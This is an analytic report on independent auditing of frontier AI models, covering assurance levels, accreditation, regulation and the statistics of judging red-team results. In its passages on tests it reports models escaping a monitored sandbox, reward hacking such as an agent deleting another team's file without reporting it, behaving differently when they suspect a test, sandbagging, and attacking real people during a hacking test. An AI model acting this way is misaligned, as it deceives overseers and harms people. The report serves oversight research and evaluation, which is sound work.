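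Suppose a developer runs its hacking test five times and reports only the lowest score, which falls just below its danger threshold. At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests but largely accepts the company's reports about the company's tests, so it might get a higher score without learning why. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, reads some of the logs and interviews staff, so it has a fair chance of discovering the other four runs. At AAL-3, the auditor sees the detailed logs and the records of how the company used its computers, so the missing runs would be hard to hide unless somebody had tampered with the records. At AAL-4, which is for readers who suspect such tampering, several teams that share no tools or suppliers check the hardware and the records, and the company offers rewards to whistleblowers.

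The levels also address an honest mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which an audit is right about the model it examined but misleads people about the company. The developer may be using a riskier model internally, or may loosen a filter the week after the test. Its public product may be well defended while the weights sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could copy them and run the model without the product's safeguards. A good score from Gray Swan on prompt injection, for instance, is evidence about only one product in one configuration.

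Independence requirements get stricter at each level. AAL-1 requires little more than standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, income spread across clients, and published terms of engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. A tester paid by the developers it audits could therefore reach AAL-2 but not AAL-3.

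Most current work is near the bottom of the scale or below it. Irregular usually spends two or three days, less than the few weeks typical of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Apollo plans to spend four months inside OpenAI, which would be long enough for AAL-2, but time is only one of the requirements.

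The paper gives its cost estimates with "very high uncertainty", so they are useful mainly for scale. Even at the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's estimate, a million dollars is about 0.005% of a top company's yearly capital spending. The obstacle to AAL-2 audits is therefore probably the shortage of qualified people rather than money.

Some of the people who designed this scale would benefit from its adoption. Of the paper's 48 authors, three worked at METR, two at Apollo, one at Transluce and one at UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, which promotes AI auditing. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, where two of the authors worked, and employees of leading AI companies, whose gifts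 METR would refuse.

Everyone on that list has a reason to want more auditing. Testers would less clearly gain from the stricter parts of the proposal, such as the AAL-3 ban on payment by the audited company or an inspector who could revoke their credentials. The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim. These interests are a reason to treat the claimed need for audits with some caution, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the distinctions between the levels, which a reader can check by asking what the auditor saw.

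### What accreditation does elsewhere

An assurance level describes an audit. Accreditation is a judgement on the organisation that carries it out, and other industries have several versions.

A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Assessors from a national body, such as UKAS in Britain, review staff training, instrument calibration and the evidence that each method works, and they watch staff carry out tests. The laboratory also takes part in proficiency testing, in which several laboratories measure the same kind of sample and compare results. Accreditation covers specific tests, so a laboratory accredited for lead can't cite that accreditation for its work on bacteria.

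CREST, an international non-profit body, reviews companies that do penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' computer systems by invitation. It examines each member company's methods, handling of clients' data and staff vetting, and it sets examinations for individual testers. Its scheme is the closest match to the work of Irregular or Gray Swan. But its examinations test whether a person can attack a network, and someone who can do that may still be poor at judging what a language model can do.

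The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, inspects the financial auditors of US public companies after they have done the work. It inspects the biggest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select audits, read the working papers and check whether the evidence supported the firm's opinion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

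Inspection has not made those audits reliably good. Brundage and colleagues cite the board's finding of deficiencies in 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022. The board chooses many of the audits it inspects because they are riskier, so the rate for all audits was probably lower. Still, the public learned about the problem because inspectors from outside the firms had read the files.

A client can't check a testing firm as thoroughly as an accreditor can. OpenAI can compare Irregular's report on GPT-6 Astra with its own results to judge the firm's competence, but it can't see how Irregular treated a Google model that behaved in the same way. An accreditor could compare both files to check whether the firm used the same effort, scoring and wording for an important customer as for a minor one. It could also examine staff shareholdings, complaints, abandoned runs and reports that became milder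 between drafts. Clients have little reason to ask about some of these things, and a client that benefited from a milder draft has a reason not to ask about it.

AI testing could also borrow proficiency tests. An accreditor might train a small model to hide a particular hacking skill, give it to several testing firms, and see which ones find it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a related way to measure quality, by checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also suggest that inspectors have a separate auditor repeat some audits with equivalent access.

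Their proposed accreditation programme would have tiers and specialities, so that a firm could qualify in cybersecurity without also qualifying in biology. A body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the programme. Its board would include significant representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Most commercial testing before release is done by the AI companies themselves or by vendors they select. The paper argues that safety claims currently depend entirely on such tests, which is too strong because governments also test models, as do researchers who examine public models without an invitation.

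### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific requirements. It asks signatories to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they are testing, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they see.

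A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe with regard to that risk. The second is when it searched early and found nobody qualified, although it must then account for the added uncertainty. This second exception is reasonable while testers are so scarce, but it gives the developer a say in who counts as qualified.

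The International Network points out that the Code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. How to recognise a qualified and independent evaluator was still under discussion in 2026. The EU's AI Office asked experts what requirements outside organisations should meet in the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), and planned a workshop for July. It later presented the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A workshop report can inform later rules, but it does not license firms or list approved ones.

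California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how much outside evaluators were involved when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Neither law, as signed, requires an outside audit or sets qualifications for auditors. A developer that used a weak tester, or none, could comply with SB 53 by reporting that truthfully.

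State lawmakers may go further. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers a growing number of state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans.

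In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

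Anthropic hires outside testers, so it has an interest in who is allowed to become one. If testers didn't need a licence, a developer could meet a testing requirement by hiring any firm that fit the statute's general wording, even one that nobody else trusted. But there are also good-faith reasons to be wary of licensing.

### Would licensing make things worse?

Licensing can protect the firms that already have licences, as happened in credit rating. From 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave certain agencies a special status, and other financial rules came to depend on their ratings. Newcomers found the status hard to get, partly because the criteria were unclear, and by the end of 2002 mergers had reduced the group to Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Congress opened up the process in 2006 and more agencies gained the status, but those three still issue the great majority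 of ratings.

An AI licence could have the same effect sooner. Irregular, METR and Apollo would be obvious early applicants, and their staff would probably help to write the criteria, because few other people know enough. A university group with a better idea but no compliance officer might never get a licence. Legal risk would make this worse, because a small newcomer would be the most exposed to lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may turn down the highest-risk systems for fear of being sued.

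Testing methods could also fall out of date, because standards bodies often take years to revise a document, while models change within months. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that an AI system that passed last month may behave differently today, so evaluators have to keep repeating their tests and adapting to updates. If a government had based a licensing exam on the July 2026 guidance, firms would have qualified by proving that they could run existing automated tests, at a time when the most alarming results were coming from agents attacking real software over many hours.

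AI testing is already concentrated among a few familiar firms, which developers choose and then cite again in the next system card. A licence with public criteria would at least give an unknown firm a way to prove itself without first winning OpenAI as a customer. Whether it did so in practice would depend on the cost of applying and who assessed applications.

How much a licence endangers testing methods depends on what it covers. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory use a method it developed itself if it can show that the method works. An AI licence could likewise require a firm to keep complete records, justify its methods, secure its test environments, disclose its conflicts and submit to spot checks, without prescribing specific tests. Those duties would not go out of date when a new model appeared. Brundage and colleagues also want to let unaccredited specialists take limited roles in audits,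 which would leave room for the university group.

A licence is most dangerous when it comes with legal protection for the developer. Some proposals would shield companies from certain lawsuits if they submit to auditing. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. Under such a system, a developer would have a strong reason to seek the most lenient licensed firm, much as the factories in Gujarat did.

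Licensed testers would be more independent if the developers they evaluate didn't pay them directly. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) considers both how to designate and oversee private verifiers and how to collect and distribute money to avoid such direct payment. If a licensed firm still depends on the developer for its next contract, its licence is better evidence that it can find a flaw than that it will report one.

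## How can an outsider judge the quality of the tests?

A licence or a signed standard is evidence about a firm in general, but readers still have to decide whether to believe a particular result. An outsider can learn a lot about how reliable a result is from the test's published design and numbers, using some arithmetic.

### What to look for in a test

If a tester reports that a new model can't break into company networks, a reader should first check whether the test required the model to break into anything, because a quiz on network security measures only knowledge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to justify the link between their tasks and the ability they claim to measure. It also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. Hacking tests are prone to this problem because a computer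 can recognise a captured flag instantly, while working out whether the victim's security staff would have noticed the intruder takes more effort. A firm that counts only flags may therefore miss whether the model can avoid detection.

Readers also need to know what the tester counted. In a UK AISI experiment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape from a weakly protected simulated sandbox while an automated monitor watched its actions. It escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Both figures are correct, but a headline may report only one of them.

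A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability unless the tester worked hard to bring that ability out. A good report discloses the tools, number of attempts and computing budget used, and whether scores were still rising when the tester stopped. Testers can also exaggerate a model's ability by repeatedly adjusting their prompts on the same questions they later report, because the prompts may suit those questions and little else. Using separate questions for tuning and scoring prevents this.

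Every model scores zero on a broken task, so readers should look for evidence that somebody has solved it. A human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks, provides that evidence and helps readers interpret the model's score. A 10% success rate could be poor or excellent, depending on how people did. In a study with Stanford that Gray Swan announced in December 2025, purpose-built AI agents outperformed most human professionals at breaking into real systems. The strength of such a comparison depends on how many people were tested and how skilled they were, so outperforming three junior staff would prove much less.

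A score also needs a margin of error. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, the range of scores to expect on other sets of similar questions. Another model that scores 87% on the same test may be no better.

Another team should be able to repeat the tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that government testers broadly agree on this and on the need for quality checks, such as reading the records of test runs. UK AISI followed similar principles when it used an AI monitor to look for cheating in test records. It compared the monitor's verdicts with cases its staff had found by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed, and it presented the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. An outsider can't rerun that study but can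 use these details to see how it might be wrong.

### What a clean result proves

A security test in which every attack fails does not prove that the system is safe, but it can be used to set an upper limit on the attack success rate. Suppose that every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

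If no attack succeeds in 60 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. If none succeeds in 300 runs, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Even a low rate matters because attackers can keep trying. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once if the true rate is at the upper limit.

| Clean test runs | Highest plausible success rate | Attacker succeeds within 100 tries | Attacker succeeds within 1,000 tries |
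|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 5% |

These are worst cases that the test can't rule out, not estimates of what will happen. Still, a tester needs about 58,000 runs without a successful attack to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of success. Few tests that rely on human experts could include that many runs.

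Public contests can reveal rare failures that a small test would probably miss, because thousands of people take part. In Gray Swan's contest of November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, trying to make them misbehave. About 2.8% of the attempts worked, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and even the most resistant model misbehaved 0.3% of the time. At that 0.3% rate, a tester who made 60 attempts would have an 84% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of at least one.

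Assuming that attempts are independent makes a model look safer than it is in some ways. Real attackers learn from failure, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it. Skill also varies so much that the average success rate is a poor guide to what an expert can do. Only 1,179 of the contestants, about a quarter, ever broke a model. On the other hand, a test that counts only successes and failures doesn't account for the possibility that a developer may notice hundreds of suspicious requests from one customer and close the account.

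Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by reporting how much effort an attack took. A British government announcement from December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. The experts could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Reporting the time taken is more informative than listing passes and failures, because a reader can judge whether a few hours would deter a particular kind of attacker.

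The formula also doesn't account for cases outside the sample. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search omitted a set of records containing a fourth incident. Even a perfect reading of the 141,000 records would have missed it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

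### Irregular's published evaluations

Irregular's account of its work on GPT-6 Astra is strong on some of these points. Astra solved 38% of the FrontierCyber challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%. If the 226 challenges are a fair sample of such problems, the 95% intervals are roughly 32% to 45% and 11% to 20%. These don't overlap, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. The successes are also convincing evidence of real hacking skill, because the targets were real, current products.

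The failures are harder to interpret. Nobody planted flaws in the FrontierCyber targets, so nobody can be sure that the unsolved challenges have solutions. Astra solved none in the "Elite" class, perhaps because it wasn't skilled enough or because those products have no flaw of the required kind. A test with planted flaws would settle the question but would be less realistic, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test. Weak elicitation could also explain some failures, since OpenAI's own staff got more out of Astra than Irregular did.

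Small samples were a bigger problem in Irregular's earlier work. When it tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, the model solved none of the four hard challenges. By the formula above, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 53% on other challenges of that kind. Running each challenge many times would not have helped much, because four challenges are too few to show how the model would do on hard problems in general. Irregular's conclusion that o3 did not pose a significant risk may well have been right, but it must have rested mainly on the testers' expert judgement. The ten long scenarios in Astra's tests have the same limitation to a lesser degree.

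Outsiders can't repeat this work because Irregular keeps most of its challenges private. Even Irregular will have trouble repeating FrontierCyber exactly, because it reports the previously unknown flaws that models find, the affected companies fix them, and the next model is tested on safer products. Irregular could keep the old versions for comparison, but over time the test would stop measuring attacks on current software.

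OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports the result of Gray Swan's prompt-injection test, which is much more useful because the card includes the number of attempts. The estimated success rate was 8.5% within 15 attempts per scenario. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success, and an attacker who made 100 would succeed 45% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because some scenarios may resist every attack while others fail quickly. But Gray Swan drew the attacks from its existing collection, and a determined attacker would write new ones for the new model, which raises the risk.

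### Gray Swan's public ranking

Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker on December 1, 2026. It publishes results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks, though not every model has taken every test. The results on reward hacking, in which an AI agent uses a shortcut to satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly, attracted the most attention. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and reported the average share of runs in which each model cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios are spread over 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

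OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and the models in Google's Gemini 4 family ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using, and filed no report. Some readers would call that carelessness. UK AISI classifies behaviour as cheating when a model goes beyond the task's scope or takes an action the rules explicitly prohibit, so the two organisations could report different cheating rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

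The number of runs isn't entirely clear. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs, so every rate would be a multiple of 0.8%. But 4.1% and 62.8% aren't multiples of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios must have had more than one variant. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so differences of a few points near the top of the table are weak evidence that one model is more honest than another. The gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be chance.

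An average can also hide where a model cheats. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but so could a model that cheats occasionally in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's weakness by not using it for that kind of task. Gray Swan has released the results for each environment free of charge, so readers can look for such patterns.

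The scenarios are ordinary office and programming jobs, and the argument for caring about them is that minor misbehaviour predicts serious misbehaviour. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes this claim in its headline. Faisal reports some evidence for it from research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. That makes the link plausible, but it doesn't show that a model with a misbehaviour rate of 8% is twice as dangerous as one with a rate of 4%.

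### Ranking companies that may be clients

According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Such a firm might favour its existing clients, or it might embarrass other developers into becoming clients. Credit rating agencies have been suspected of the latter when they rate companies that didn't ask to be rated, a practice known as unsolicited rating.

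Gray Swan has published poor results for a business partner, which it would hardly have done if it were simply protecting its partners. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 further benchmarks, yet attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which was also the easiest model to break in the November contest. The reward hacking results could suggest favouritism, because OpenAI and Anthropic hold the top seven places and both cite Gray Swan in their system cards. However, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, worse than some of Google's models, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on prompt injection.

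Nvidia's bad result could also help Gray Swan, though, because Gray Swan sells protection. The tracker's changelog for December 2 lists prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron marked "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently one that Gray Swan hardened itself. If so, the company is ranking its own product on its own test. That is acceptable if the label is prominent and readers understand it, but an outside team should run that comparison.

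Clients could also gain an advantage even if Gray Swan treated everyone identically. A developer that buys private tests learns what kinds of attack Gray Swan uses and can train its next model to resist them, so that model would do better on the public tracker. There is no evidence that this explains the ranking, and the training may make the models safer in general. But Gray Swan could help readers judge the ranking by marking which developers had bought tests or defences in the past year, and which had seen material resembling the public benchmarks.

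### When the model suspects a test

All these checks assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

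A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behavior. Anthropic tried to measure how often the suspicion did change behavior by looking at the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs in 43% of the records that the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic barely estimated whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That seems fair, since a reader needs the size of the effect to correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does list the possibility that its models are aware of tests more often than the company believes.

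A hypothetical example shows how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested could distort the results. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.2% when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester will see it cheat in about 1% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its everyday runs, it will cheat in about 18% of those.

The tester could look only at runs in which the model did not suspect a test, but 4% of a 125-run test is just five runs, and finding no cheating in five runs is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to 45%. The tester also has to recognise suspicion, usually by reading the model's reasoning, a method that is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for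 earlier models was about 6 minutes. Such a model could also suspect a test without showing it in its written reasoning.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects some tests more than others. A model can't fake capturing a flag in a hacking exercise, so a successful attack is still good evidence of ability, though a suspicious model might fail on purpose. Suspicion most weakens tests of what a model tends to do, including Apollo's work and Gray Swan's measurements of how often models cheat. Testers can help by making scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, but later models may recognize even these as tests.

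*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) argues that bad behaviour still counts when the model thinks the setting is simulated. The paper, by a UK AISI team, examines why Anthropic's Mythos 5 acted against real people during a hacking test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A tester who excused all bad behaviour by a model that suspected a simulation would therefore excuse too much. Good behaviour by such a model deserves more doubt, because a model with something to hide would also behave well.

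### Planted flaws

A proficiency test with planted faults would show whether a testing firm notices problems. The test must include some models without faults, or a firm could get a perfect score by reporting a fault in every model. Ten models would be enough to learn something, because a firm that knew five had faults and guessed which ones would have a 1 in 252 chance of sorting them all correctly.

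Researchers already run such exercises, called auditing games. In December 2025, UK AISI published one that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. One team prepared the models, and another could not reliably identify which ones were sandbagging. This result is a reason for caution about the methods and about how much a firm with three days and less access can detect.

No commercial testing firm appears to have published its score on a blind exercise of this kind. A firm might reasonably object that an artificial fault is easier or harder to find than a natural one, and that a bad score would drive away customers who didn't understand the test. The first objection is a reason to vary the faults. The second is weaker, since the firms publish comparable scores for their clients' models. One way to start might be an exercise with several firms, in which each sees its own result before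 deciding whether to allow publication.

### Two testers on one model

When two teams test the same model separately, a reader can learn which findings depend on one team's methods. The investigation of Mythos 5 is a rare public example. UK AISI and Anthropic each analysed the model's behaviour and published their reports on the same day in October 2026. UK AISI also recreated the original test in simulation, saw the same kind of behaviour and found similar results in other companies' models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both teams found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The possible reasons, better training and awareness of being tested, have opposite implications for safety, so a reader learns more from seeing the disagreement than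 from a joint report that left it out.

Both teams had a stake in the findings, because Anthropic had built the model and UK AISI had run the test that went wrong. A third party with the same records would have been a stronger check. Two analyses of an incident that both organisations have already admitted are also easier to arrange than two full tests of an unreleased model in the weeks before a launch.

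A cheaper option would be for two firms to test the same model on a small shared set of tasks, each with its own methods, and publish both scores. A large difference would show how much the result depended on elicitation. If the scores were close, readers could have more confidence in the parts of each firm's work that nobody else had repeated, though two firms that use the same tools may miss the same things.

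### Comparing forecasts with events

The most direct way to judge a tester would be to check whether its predictions come true. No published study appears to have compared testers' verdicts with what happened after the models were released, partly because the verdicts are too vague to score. For example, it is hard to think of an event that would have disproved Irregular's verdict that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker "only limited assistance".

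A tester could instead estimate the probability that somebody will publish a universal jailbreak for a model within 30 days of its release. If it gives 10% for each of 20 models, about two of them should be jailbroken in that time. If eight are, the tester was badly overconfident in the safeguards, since the chance of that many would be less than one in a thousand if its estimates were right.

Checking a tester's forecasts against outcomes works best for frequent, visible events. Catastrophes are rare, and nobody could check a forecast of one in 10,000 for a single model. Criminals also don't disclose which model they used. If a developer responds to a warning by strengthening its safeguards, the predicted event may not happen, and the forecast then looks too pessimistic. Testers can partly solve this by forecasting for a fixed configuration and recording any later changes. Readers would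 learn more about a firm from even a modest record of forecasts about jailbreaks and newly discovered flaws than from another mention in a system card.

### How much can testers publish?

Publishing a test in full would let anyone check it, but would also make some tests dangerous and ruin others. A detailed jailbreak gives readers instructions for misuse, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Some testers add a canary string, a unique marker that helps detect when this has happened, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks that only withholding a large part of the test set substantially reduces the risk. Even then, developers can use the released part to generate similar practice questions.

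Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason. But outsiders who can't see the questions can't spot a badly worded scenario or an unfair scoring rule, so the firm's page for reporting errors is of limited use to them.

The Canadian institute suggests sharing different amounts with different audiences. The developer can have the full details of an attack. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public gets enough to interpret the result, such as general information about the questions, how the testers built and validated them, and perhaps some invented examples. This makes sense, but it works only if a government or other trusted body inspects the material, because the owner's description of a private test is no substitute for outside examination.

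Testers could also publish old questions once they have replaced them. Readers would see the quality of the work a year late, and the firm would lose little because it no longer used those questions. The firm could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test set before testing, to show that it had not dropped an awkward question after seeing the results. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals nothing about the contents. Publishing retired jailbreaks requires more caution, because an attack that no longer works on the newest model may still work on older models that are still in use.

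## What do published reviews and disagreements with developers show?

A tester gives better evidence of its independence by publishing a finding the developer would rather have kept quiet than by publishing a favourable report. Both an honest tester examining a safe model and a tester trying to keep a customer will write favourable reports, and readers can't tell the two apart. Criticism is more informative because a tester who publishes it risks losing access, goodwill or the next contract.

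However, a tester can look independent by choosing disagreements that don't harm the developer, such as calling for more research or faulting the reasoning behind a conclusion it accepts. In the earlier example of 200 firms, half of them rigorous, an adverse finding raised confidence in a firm from 50% to 86%, assuming only 5% of the weaker firms had one. If 20% of the weaker firms published harmless criticism to improve their image, confidence would rise only to 60%. An adverse finding is therefore stronger evidence if it contradicted something the developer had said in public or put a decision in doubt.

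Developers can also choose which outside testers to let in, and one with a lot to hide may refuse them all. Public criticism therefore falls mostly on the companies that allow testing, and ranking developers by the number of published criticisms would put the most open ones at the bottom. On its home page, METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in assessing risks. xAI is not on the list, although its Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs. The list doesn't show whether METR asked to work with xAI or whether xAI refused.

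METR, which takes donations but no fees from developers, has the best-documented record of public disagreement with them.

### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version and judged Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. METR also said that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that its methods would not have held up if a developer had tried to game the review.

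Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026. The team also read a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

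METR objected mainly to Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had looked for dangerous hidden goals in Opus 4.6 and found no evidence of any. That is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden such goals from the tests, and Anthropic argued that it very probably couldn't. METR rated its agreement with this claim as "uncertain". It expected models to recognise artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected their behaviour. METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had searched for cheating differently each time. The cheating suggested to METR that Anthropic's tests might have missed other problems.

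The second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Its evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not expect to reliably catch worrying new abilities.

METR sent Anthropic its draft review on February 25, and Anthropic revised the report. METR then dropped six minor objections and two that it had rated significant. One of the significant objections was that Anthropic had traced dangerous goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, although such goals could also arise in other stages. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the review of the original. Publishing both is good practice because otherwise a developer could erase criticism by correcting its text just before publication.

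Readers cannot see all of the exchange. METR marked some objections as resolved by private correspondence, and could not always say what had changed its mind. It did explain one case, in which Anthropic had disclosed flaws in an experiment on whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried about uncaught errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A tester anxious to please Anthropic would probably have left out the second reaction.

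### A survey of sixteen people

METR's next review, in May 2026, was harsher. It covered the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company again relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

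This time Anthropic gave METR the list of survey questions, an internal review and some results of its monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR explained why it thought the survey was weak evidence. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

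The survey's wording also leaned towards a reassuring result. Anthropic told employees that the survey would help rule a danger level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic then followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR separately objected to the logic, arguing that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for example by running every experiment while people still set the direction.

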